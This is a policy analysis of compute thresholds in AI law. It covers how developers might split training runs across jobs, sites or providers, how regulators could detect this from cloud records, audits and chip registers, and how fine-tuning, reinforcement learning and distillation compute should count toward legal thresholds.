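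*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists three weaknesses of a compute threshold. Developers can structure their compute to stay under it, better algorithms make it less effective, and training after the main run can change a model's abilities while using too little compute to cross the threshold. An aggregation rule addresses only the first. If a developer adds 5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, the combined total is 9.5 × 10^25, which is still below 10^26 even though the model may be much more dangerous.

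Hooker and De Mooy show that compute doesn't define risk and that a fixed threshold goes out of date. Heim and Koessler would accept most of that. Whether compute is a bad filter depends on how little of it is needed to train a dangerous model, and neither Hooker nor De Mooy establishes that amount. A small model beating a larger one in general tests doesn't establish it either, unless the small model can do something the law is meant to prevent.

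Regular review would help keep a threshold up to date, if the reviewer can both raise and lower it. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Anthropic recommends a review at least once a year and accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill, the responsible official would have to review the threshold every two years and take improvements in algorithms into account. The official could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though those improvements are the main reason to lower it.

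### The dispute over 10^25

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects more to the level of the threshold than to the use of compute as the measure. In October he criticised Anthropic's draft bill in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. On 30 November he added that smaller firms would find the compliance costs harder to absorb than the large laboratories would. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports this argument and puts 10^25 FLOPs at about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models.

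A training run of 10^25 operations is no longer at the frontier. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that such a run would cost about $7 million. If computing has kept getting cheaper at the rate they cite, it would now cost about $3.5 million, which many start-ups could pay.

But a start-up that spends $3.5 million on a training run is far below $1 billion a year in research spending, and Anthropic's framework exempts any developer that meets neither the revenue nor the spending test. Developer C in the example above would have no obligations under it. Almost any company that spends $1 billion a year on developing large models will have one above 10^25, so the revenue and spending tests probably determine which companies the framework covers, and the compute threshold mainly determines which of their models it covers.

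Few companies would have met the revenue test a year ago. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* reports that every dedicated model developer except OpenAI and Anthropic had annual revenue below $1 billion in late 2025. That comparison excludes Google and Meta, which sell many other things, and some of the smaller developers may have passed $500 million since then. Sacks's "eventually" is partly justified, since a growing company would become subject to the full set of duties once its revenue passed $500 million.

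His objection is much stronger if the bill omits the money tests. Baker Botts attributes them to the June framework and doesn't say whether the draft keeps them. The tests would limit the bill to a few large companies. Without them, its threshold of 10^25 would indeed bind many companies that are nowhere near the frontier.

The level of the threshold also affects how hard it is to split a run. If a law counted each job separately, a developer with a run of 10^27 operations would need at least ten jobs to stay within a limit of 10^26, and at least a hundred to stay within 10^25. Each extra division between sites or companies adds costs, so a lower threshold makes hiding a leading model more expensive. If financial tests already exempt small developers, a legislature can set the lower threshold without burdening them.

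### Testing capabilities instead

In June 2026 the Trump administration took a different approach with Executive Order 14409. According to De Mooy, it directs a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for testing advanced models, with access to the models for up to 30 days before release. The tests are classified, and the White House has decided to keep the framework secret too. Developers take part voluntarily, since an executive order can't create new duties without a statute.

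A good capability test measures danger more directly than compute does. It can identify a small model that is good at cyberattacks and clear a large one that isn't. But if the test is secret, developers can't run it themselves, so they don't know in advance which of their models the government will treat as covered. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict this before a training run ends. She points out that American export rules have long published simple limits, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. An AI rule could do the same, with a public compute or capability screen followed by secret tests.

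Capability tests also come too late to govern the start of a training run. Amodei's proposals of 30 November, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarizes, would have companies assess the risks of training and internal use as well as of release, and would let the government block training when a model's abilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards. Testers can examine a half-trained model or its predecessor, but on the first day of a new run there is no new model to test. A rule that applies from that day needs a quantity the developer already knows, and planned compute is the obvious one.

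Splitting a training run doesn't change the result of a capability test, because a model trained in three jobs is just as good at writing malicious code as one trained in a single run. But if a compute threshold decides which developers must submit their models for testing, a developer that has split its run to stay below the threshold will not submit its model, and the government will have to learn of the run in some other way.

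## How could a regulator tell that several computing jobs are one training run?

A developer can split a training run over time, as in the opening example, where each job continued from the previous job's saved model. It can also split the run across several sites, which train the same model during the same weeks and combine their results as they go.

Dividing a run into consecutive jobs is much simpler than dividing it among sites. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, note that the technical work stays almost the same and only the logistics change. Consecutive jobs also give an outsider less to notice, because the only link between them is a file containing the saved model. At two bytes per parameter, that file would be about 810 gigabytes for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and it moves once between one job and the next. Sites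 that train a model together have to exchange data repeatedly, and a cloud provider can measure that traffic.

Like an interrupted job, a run split across several sites can be innocent, because a single site may not have enough electricity. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the power demand of the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts, and report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to enlarge single sites first. When a regulator finds a run spread over several sites, the most likely reason is that the company needed more power.

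Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training because one organization coordinates the sites. They reserve "decentralised" for projects where community members contribute their own chips and no central body is in charge.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

When a model is trained across many chips, each group of chips usually holds its own copy of the model and works through a different batch of text. At the end of the batch, each group has a list of proposed changes, with one number for every parameter. The groups average their lists, make the same changes to every copy and start the next batch. Without the averaging, the copies would become different models. The chips may exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

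Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over a home internet connection that uploads 60 million bits a second. Sending and receiving one full list of changes at 32 bits per parameter would involve about 43 trillion bits and take about eight days. The model's training took about 235,000 updates, so exchanging a full list at every update would take about 5,000 years.

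For a long time, anyone who wanted to train a leading model had to put thousands of chips in one place and connect them with specialized equipment, which made large training runs easy to find.

### What low-communication training changed

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for longer before the sites combine their copies of the model. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site processes up to 500 batches between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that this cuts traffic between sites 500-fold with only a small loss in the model's performance. It would reduce the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to ten.

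Later methods also compress each exchange, for example by sending only the largest changes. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each participant process 30 batches between exchanges and then compress the changes more than 146-fold. Together, these steps reduce the traffic by a factor of about 4,400.

Covenant-72B's developers said in March 2026 that it was the largest collaborative training run yet conducted over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware, generally at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, could join. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent. So the method works at this size, although Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind today's leading models.

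A smaller run showed that the hardware did not need to be specialized. *Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, describes how 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days, with nodes free to join or leave at any time. The run achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a comparable run on H100 chips in a data centre.

The compute figures below come from multiplying parameters by tokens by six.

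| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone |

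Covenant-72B used about 1/20 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about 1/200 of the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but doubted that they would catch up this decade. The legal thresholds are fixed and much easier to reach. If 20-fold growth continued, an open run would reach 10^25 about a year after Covenant-72B and 10^26 in under two years.

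That growth may not last, because somebody has to supply the chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins using spare capacity on volunteers' computers. Epoch AI calculates that at peak speed the project could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to exceed the European threshold but not the American one.

Spreading a run over several sites also wastes compute. In the experiments Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect on the model as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. A model that needed 8 × 10^25 operations at one site would need about 1.2 × 10^26 across eight. If the law adds up the compute from all the sites, the split would push the run over a threshold of 10^26.

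Open projects recruit in public, so a regulator can easily find them. A company that secretly spreads a run across its own sites is harder to find. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a well-funded developer could feasibly evade rules designed to detect only large clusters, though at extra cost and with more risk of discovery if regulators take countermeasures. One countermeasure is a better definition of a cluster.

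### Which machines count as one cluster?

Under President Biden's 2023 order, companies had to report a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, were linked at more than 100 gigabits a second and had a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. If a company had two data centres that could each perform 6 × 10^19 operations a second, the order didn't add their speeds together, so neither reached the threshold even if both were training the same model.

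The level was also high for its purpose. A cluster a tenth as fast could complete 10^26 operations in 116 days at full speed. A developer with such a cluster had to report a run of that size under the order's separate rule for models, but did not have to report the cluster itself. The government would therefore have had no independent sign that the developer could carry out the run.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. It would have counted machines as one cluster if they were "transitively connected" by links faster than 300 gigabits a second. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even without a direct link between A and C. The company's two data centres would then count as one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second if the link between them was fast enough.

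But the proposal also tripled the required link speed, so it would have excluded a 200-gigabit-a-second cluster that the order covered. The department's explanation refers to "networking", but the rule says "data center networking", so a company could argue that a long-distance cable between two cities doesn't count.

Low-communication training makes any condition based on connection speed less useful. A home connection of 60 million bits a second is 5,000 times slower than the proposed minimum, yet people have already trained models over connections roughly that slow. A law that counts only machines with fast links will leave out sites that train models over slow ones.

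Rahman suggests measuring memory too, because speed alone doesn't determine how large a model a site can help to train. A draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues would require owners to register any cluster faster than 16 H100 chips, a threshold about 6,000 times lower than the 2023 order's. Rahman would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in those 16 chips. By Rahman's estimate, this would raise the cost of secretly developing a model of 10^25 operations by about half. It would still exempt ordinary research workstations, which have four to eight chips.

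A cluster rule can only identify places where a large run could happen. The duty to add up the parts of a run belongs in the rule for models. The Commerce proposal applied to any "training run" above 10^26 operations and defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. This broad definition doesn't settle whether three successive jobs are one process or three. The proposal could have settled this by stating that all jobs that update the same model form one training run.

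### Adding up jobs from cloud records

Many developers rent their chips, so cloud providers hold records of what they used. Seferis and Fist propose a method for finding split runs in those records, based on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model.
2. Providers can measure each job's chips, duration, network traffic and similar quantities without looking at the customer's code or data.
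3. Providers verify who their customers are, under what is usually known as a know-your-customer rule.
4. Providers report large jobs, and who ran them, to each other or to a central body.
5. Developers want to finish a new model in a reasonable time, at most about 18 months.

The second assumption is the safest. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of technical ways to enforce AI rules, Ansari (2026) rates cloud records as ready to use because providers already collect most of them for billing and maintenance. The first assumption is plausible for a run of 10^27 operations but less so for one just above 10^26, which needs about a tenth of the compute. The fourth is still mostly a proposal. Seferis and Fist see the obstacle as political, since governments with different laws would have to agree on a common procedure.

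The method first sorts jobs into three classes. A job counts as training if the customer says it is. Otherwise, its class depends on three measurements: its total operations, its speed and the capacity of the links between its machines. Each has a set level. A job that reaches all three levels counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as potentially training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the level for total operations a hundred times lower, at 10^24, so that the pieces of a larger run aren't missed.

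In the hypothetical jobs below, the speed level is 10^18 operations a second and the chips are H100s at peak speed.

| Job, not declared as training | At least 10^24 operations? | At least 10^18 a second? | Fast links? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 12,000 chips for 40 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training |
| Chatbot service, 5,000 chips for a month | Yes | Yes | No | Potentially training |
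| Weather simulation, 200 chips for a week | No | No | Yes | Potentially training |
| University experiment, one server with 8 chips for a month | No | No | No | Not training |

The weather simulation is a false alarm, but Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they consider an unnecessary inspection much less serious than a missed training run. They also argue that a developer can disguise a training job only by adding activity to it. The training still needs the same operations at the same speed, so the job would remain above the levels whatever else the developer ran alongside it.

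This is a reasonable argument, but Seferis and Fist report no experiment to test it, and they acknowledge that the public data on cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. The closest evidence comes from classifiers that learned to recognize training from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that these classifiers identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody was trying to fool them, and Ansari found no systematic test of how they perform against deliberate evasion.

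A regulator using a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate could still have to check many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 large jobs include 100 training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of the training runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs. It would find 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so about five in six of its alarms would be false.

After sorting the jobs, the method takes all of a customer's jobs that are or might be training and adds up the computing used by those that ran one after another. It separately adds up the computing used by jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. It then combines the two, so that a run split in both ways still gets a single total. If a total reaches the legal threshold, the regulator inspects the customer.

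If each of the three jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations lasted 40 days, the method would classify all of them as training. The developer's total would be 4 × 10^25 after the first job and 8 × 10^25 after the second. It would pass 10^26 halfway through the third, on day 100 of 120. If the developer had to book its chips in advance, the provider could give a warning when it received the third booking.

The method treats successive jobs by one customer as possibly one run, even without evidence that the second job started from the first job's saved model. A customer that trained three unrelated models would therefore have to show that they were separate, as it would under a presumption based on common control.

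Now suppose the developer runs two of the jobs with one provider and the third with another. The first provider's records show 8 × 10^25 and the second's show 4 × 10^25, so neither total reaches the threshold. Only someone with both sets of records could find the combined total, as with structured deposits at several banks.

Pooling the records doesn't help if the jobs belong to three different companies, because the method totals each customer's jobs separately. To link the jobs, the regulator would need to know who controls each company or have a record of the saved model passing between them.

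A European regulator would face a further difficulty because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, according to a report on compute thresholds by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They suggest considering a voluntary arrangement, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for data to support its declaration. Developers with something to hide wouldn't ask for the data, so the arrangement would only help honest developers prove their figures.

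### How many customers would the speed limit flag?

Seferis and Fist add a second test, a limit on computing speed so low that anyone who stayed below it would need three to four years to train a leading model. By then, they argue, other developers would have moved far ahead and governments would have had time to react.

A threshold of 10^26 operations spread over three years gives a limit of about 10^18 operations a second. An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so roughly 1,100 H100s at peak speed would reach the limit. Each of the three jobs in the example runs at about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second, eleven times the limit, so the method would flag the customer at the first job rather than on day 100.

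But the method would also flag many other customers. It triggers an inspection if either the total or the speed is too high, and a customer that rents 1,100 chips for a single day exceeds the speed limit, even though the chips perform at most about 10^23 operations that day, a thousandth of the threshold. Chatbot services and scientific simulations of this size would also be flagged, because any job at that speed automatically counts as possible training.

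Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. If customers rented a tenth of them in blocks of 1,100, the limit would flag about 1,400 customers. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the limit would be about 110 chips, and it would flag about 14,000 customers if they rented the same tenth in blocks of that size. Seferis and Fist assume that inspections are affordable because only a few companies can pay for frontier training, but this limit would flag many more customers than that.

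The regulator could apply the speed limit only once a customer's total had reached a tenth of the threshold. In the example, the developer would reach that total, 10^25 operations, on day 10 of the first job, early enough for an inspector to act. A customer running at exactly the speed limit would take about 110 days to reach it, and most short jobs never would. The regulator could also start with a written question about which model each job trained, which costs much less than a visit.

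There is also reason to doubt that slow training is safe. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a weapon, it can do so even if the training took three years and other companies have better models by then. Treating slow training as safe makes sense if the worry is that a secretive developer might overtake everyone else.

The test for data exchange has become less reliable faster than the rest of the method. Seferis and Fist argue that traffic between sites would be large enough to detect even after a thousandfold reduction, but the training of Covenant-72B has since reduced it about 4,400-fold. They also say that a training job shouldn't normally exchange data with the outside world, so any exchange is suspicious. That claim is harder to defend now that leading companies train across several data centres for ordinary reasons. Kryś and colleagues add that the pattern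 of the exchanges may not stay recognizable, and that the traffic will be hard to interpret unless providers share information.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if sites could train a model together while exchanging almost no data. When they wrote, the known experiments with low-communication training had used models of up to a billion parameters, and Seferis and Fist were unsure whether the approach would scale. It has since worked for Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, although the sites training that model still exchanged data throughout.

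### Developers that own their chips

A developer that trains on its own chips has no outside provider to keep records. Some of the largest developers are also cloud providers, so the company reporting the jobs would be the one the law is meant to check. The regulator then has to rely on the developer's own records and on ways of testing them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) contains the most detailed published scheme for such records. The scheme is meant to verify that companies have slowed their AI research, but a threshold law could use the same logs. Each company would record all the chip time it used. For every research job, the log would give the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any other jobs it started. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

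Dean and Larsen's log would record which model a job used when the company was serving customers or running a model internally, but not for research jobs, which include training. To enforce a threshold law, a regulator would also need the log to list the saved model each training job started from and the one it produced. An auditor could then follow the chain through all three jobs and add up their compute.

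Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their scheme could withstand a determined company. With extra measures, they claim, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure. A large training run could still fit within that error. In late 2025, the largest data centres held chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. A company that ran that many at 40 per cent of peak speed for a year would perform about 3.8 × 10^27 operations. If the 6 per cent that auditors missed all went into training one model, that would be more than 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American threshold.

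Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare the formula-based and hardware-based estimates of training compute. The two can differ by a factor of two even when the reporting is honest, while a tenfold gap would suggest false reporting. The comparison helps check a declared job, but it can't reveal an undeclared one. If the developer in the example declared only the last of its three jobs, both methods would correctly give 4 × 10^25 for that job.

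They also suggest working backwards from a model's performance to the compute it probably used. The developer's finished model should perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, three times the declared figure. But Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. A surprisingly good model could therefore result from a split run or from a year's progress in training methods. The comparison could justify asking questions but wouldn't by itself prove that the developer had split a run.

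Other sources of evidence don't depend on the developer's honesty. The last column below follows Ansari's ratings.

| Source of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns advanced chips, and how many | What the chips are doing | Near-term |
| Chip location checks | Whether chips are where the owner says | What the chips are doing | Near-term, if done in software |
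| Electricity records | That a large computing site is running | Whether it is training a model | Ready for rough detection |
| Site inspections | What hardware and records are at a site | What happens elsewhere or after the visit | Ready |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations the chips performed | Which model the operations trained | Needs research |

A chip register is feasible largely because few factories make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023). A regulator could use it to identify the companies capable of a run above the threshold, including those that had never declared one. Counters on the chips would measure compute directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that governance features of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips had them. The regulator would also need the developer's logs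 to work out which model the counted operations were for.

Rahman also recommends auditing companies' purchases. Secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B across many sites would require hundreds of millions of dollars of chips, premises and staff, and purchases that large are hard to hide in a market economy. This evidence is most useful against a company that isn't supposed to be training large models, because a well-known developer buys that many chips anyway.

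Whistleblowers can reveal that several jobs belong to one plan, which a regulator can't learn from hardware records. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports, and the Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. Rahman would extend such rewards to reports of unauthorized training runs. The EU's AI Act already applies the bloc's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act.

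Rewards of this kind work only if the penalties are large. With the $1 million fine in the earlier example, an informant would receive at most $300,000, which may not be enough for an engineer who expects never to work in the industry again.

Rahman points out that each additional site involves more people who might reveal the run. Splitting a run over time doesn't add people in this way, because the same team can carry it out in the same building. But the engineers who resume training each time know that it's the same model, so the regulator needs only one of them to come forward.

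### Does decentralized training make thresholds unworkable?

The policy writer Dean Ball took the pessimistic view in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He objected in particular to know-your-customer rules that apply only when a customer uses a certain amount of compute at one facility. He argued that publishing that amount would show anyone who wanted to avoid the rule how small to make each part of the run.

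Ball acknowledged that nobody knew whether a run could span data centres with different owners or work across different types of chips. The open runs of 2026 have largely shown that both are possible, at least for small models, which supports his argument. Covenant-72B used chips from independent contributors, and Pluralis-8B ran mostly on consumer graphics cards.

Ball is right to criticize per-facility thresholds, but their flaw is that they count compute by facility. The main AI laws count it by model, wherever the training takes place. Decentralized training doesn't exempt a developer from those laws, although it may make violations harder to discover. Ball's real disagreement with Seferis and Fist is therefore about how much a regulator can find out.

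A regulator with records from all the main providers could probably detect a large training run split across rented chips. The developer can divide the computing operations among providers but still needs all of them, so the regulator should notice a customer with a very large total. Detection is much less likely if providers don't share records, if some of them are in countries that won't cooperate, or if the developer owns its chips.

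The size of the run also matters, and Ball's warning applies more to runs of 10^25 operations than to runs of 10^27. Ball himself wasn't very worried about leading companies hiding their training, and Epoch AI expects them to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. A secret run of 10^27 operations would be expensive, conspicuous and slower than a competitor's. A run of 10^25 needs a hundredth of the compute, and open projects could reach that size soon.

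His wider claim, that compute thresholds won't last, depends more on falling prices and better algorithms than on where the chips are.

An experiment could settle whether investigators can detect split training runs, though not the argument about algorithms. A few cloud providers could run training jobs split over time and across sites, then mix the records with those of their ordinary customers. Investigators could then try to find the split runs without knowing which jobs were which. The number of split runs they missed and the number of innocent customers they flagged would be better evidence than either side has now.

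## Which compute should count when a model is built from earlier models?

A regulator that finds all of a developer's computing jobs still has to decide which ones count toward a model's total. The three jobs in the opening example clearly do, because each continued the same training. But developers also build new models from finished ones, sometimes without repeating the training that gave the earlier models their abilities.

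The most common way to build on an earlier model is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller, selected set of data, for example to make it better at mathematics. Developers also apply reinforcement learning after pre-training, the main training run. Both methods change the parameters of an existing model, so a law has to specify whether the new compute is added to the old.

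In distillation, a "student" model is trained to imitate a "teacher" model, usually a larger one, using either text the teacher has written or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. The student contains none of the teacher's parameters, but it performs better than it would have without the teacher. A law could count only the compute used to train the student, or also count the compute the teacher used to generate the student's training data, or count both of these plus the compute used to train the teacher.

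Model expansion copies a small trained model's parameters into part of a larger model, which then needs less training than it would from scratch. Merging combines the parameters of several trained models, often by averaging them. With both methods, the new model's own training may be only a small part of the total compute used to produce it.

### What the legal texts count

The EU's AI Act applies its 10^25 threshold to the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, this includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's development, even after release. A provider that starts below the threshold must therefore keep checking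 the total for as long as it develops the model.

The guidelines also say how to treat several less obvious uses of compute:

| Use of compute | Counts towards the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters went into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
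| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

These counting rules still appear to be in use. A July summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes no change in how to count compute. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

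California's SB 53 also adds the developer's later training to the original run, but it doesn't mention synthetic data or teachers.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that President Biden's order, now revoked, didn't say whether fine-tuning counted and didn't address distillation. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have included fine-tuning.

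### When a base model receives more training

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25 more. If a law adds the stages together, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above a threshold of 10^26. If the law counts only the new compute in each project, neither project reaches the threshold, so the law never applies.

SB 53 would add the compute from the two stages. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, apparently would not have, because on Pistillo and Villalobos's reading it counted fine-tuning only if the base model was already above 10^26. It would therefore have ignored the extra 3 × 10^25 in this example, where that compute determines whether the model is covered, but counted it for a model that was already covered.

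Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the compute used for the original training, whether in one round or several. They don't want regulators to track every small adjustment, which typically takes less than 1 per cent. In the example, the fine-tuning takes 37.5 per cent, so it would count.

Their 15 per cent comes from the scaling data in a well-known 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla. A model's error in predicting text varies by about 1 per cent for reasons unrelated to compute, so they look for an improvement of 2 per cent, which is unlikely to be chance. In the Chinchilla data, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. The compute must therefore grow by a factor of

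0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15.

Erben and colleagues suggest a different minimum. Developers wouldn't have to track minor techniques in detail if these together made up less than 20 per cent of total training compute, unless the regulator asked. The fine-tuning in the example is 27 per cent of the total, so it would count under this rule too.

Neither minimum would let a developer hide much compute. If the base model took 9 × 10^25 operations and the fine-tuning 1.2 × 10^25, the true total would be 1.02 × 10^26, but the fine-tuning would be only 13 per cent of the original and wouldn't count. With a 15 per cent minimum, a model can exceed the threshold by at most 15 per cent before the law applies. (Pistillo and Villalobos also write that their rule would cover models that began with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. That doesn't follow, because such a model would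 need almost six times its original compute again to reach 10^26.)

The 15 per cent rule is weak because it measures the gain from additional general training, while other kinds of training can achieve far more with less compute. Epoch AI gives an example in a 2025 article written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, which develops models subject to these laws. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably the same model after reinforcement learning and other training in step-by-step reasoning. The score on a test of difficult science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent, and on hard mathematics problems from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so it would not have counted under the 15 per cent rule.

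OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures, and the extra training doesn't explain the whole gain, because o1-high also spent longer on each answer. But other models have also improved a lot with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning that took about 2 per cent of its original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved a language model using 1 per cent or less of its original compute.

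Counting every operation wouldn't solve this problem either, because this kind of training can be too small to take a model over the threshold, as De Mooy warned. A simple total treats all operations as equal, but Epoch AI argues that they no longer are. A law could give more weight to reasoning training, but Epoch AI concedes that nobody yet understands well enough how much each kind of compute contributes.

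Reasoning training may soon be too large for any of these minimums to exclude. Epoch AI reported that the compute used for it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that rate, a stage that started at 5 per cent of the original compute would pass 15 per cent within about three months, though the rate can't continue once reasoning training uses much of a developer's hardware.

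A developer already knows how much compute it has spent on its own model, so there is little reason to let it leave any stage out of the count. A minimum below which compute need not be counted is more useful for outsiders who adapt the model.

### When a student learns from a teacher

Distillation can change the total far more than fine-tuning does. Suppose a developer trains a student with 2 × 10^25 operations, using a trillion tokens of text written by a teacher with 400 billion parameters. The teacher itself took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the teacher used

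2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations

to write the text.

| What the law adds to the student's training | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing the text | 2.08 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing the text and training the teacher | 2.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

The European Commission's method gives 2.08 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer keeps the teacher model's text private and 2 × 10^25 FLOP if the text is publicly accessible. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. If the developer kept only a tenth of the teacher model's output, the teacher would have generated ten trillion tokens, and the total for private text would rise to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

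Generating the data adds only 4 per cent in this example, but its share can be much larger. Epoch AI reports that it took about 25 per cent of the pre-training budget for phi-4, a language model trained largely on synthetic data. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from it took about 10^11. A law that counted only the learning would have left out more than 99 per cent of the compute.

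Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games, because the games depended on the state of the model in training and would be worth much less to another model. By the same reasoning, they would count a teacher model's compute when it supplies probabilities, but not when it writes text that any developer could reuse. In the example, the teacher would use about the same compute either way, so the student's total would depend on the format of the teacher's output. The Commission's rule avoids this problem for private data, and it fits the Act better because the Act explicitly mentions synthetic data.

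Whether to count the teacher's training compute is a harder question. Epoch AI objects that current rules ignore this compute even though it largely determines what the student can learn. It also notes that the rules leave out the training of reward models, which OpenAI researchers credited for part of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

But adding all of the teacher's compute would overstate the student's capabilities. The student in the example is almost certainly less capable than a model trained directly with 2.2 × 10^26 operations. If the same teacher had fifty students, the law would count its training compute fifty times. And since much public text now comes from language models, a developer that trained on web pages could have to count the compute of teachers it didn't know about.

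Pistillo and Villalobos propose a simpler rule, under which the law would cover a student whenever its teacher was above the threshold. They are concerned about a developer that trains a large teacher, never releases it and sells only the student. Under SB 53, training the teacher would already make that company a frontier developer. But the student would apparently fall below the threshold for a frontier model, so the company wouldn't have to publish a report on it. Their rule would close this gap without treating the student as if it had used 2.2 × 10^26 operations. It would work best where the same company trained both models and knows how much compute each used.

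### Should the threshold be lower for models that reuse earlier work?

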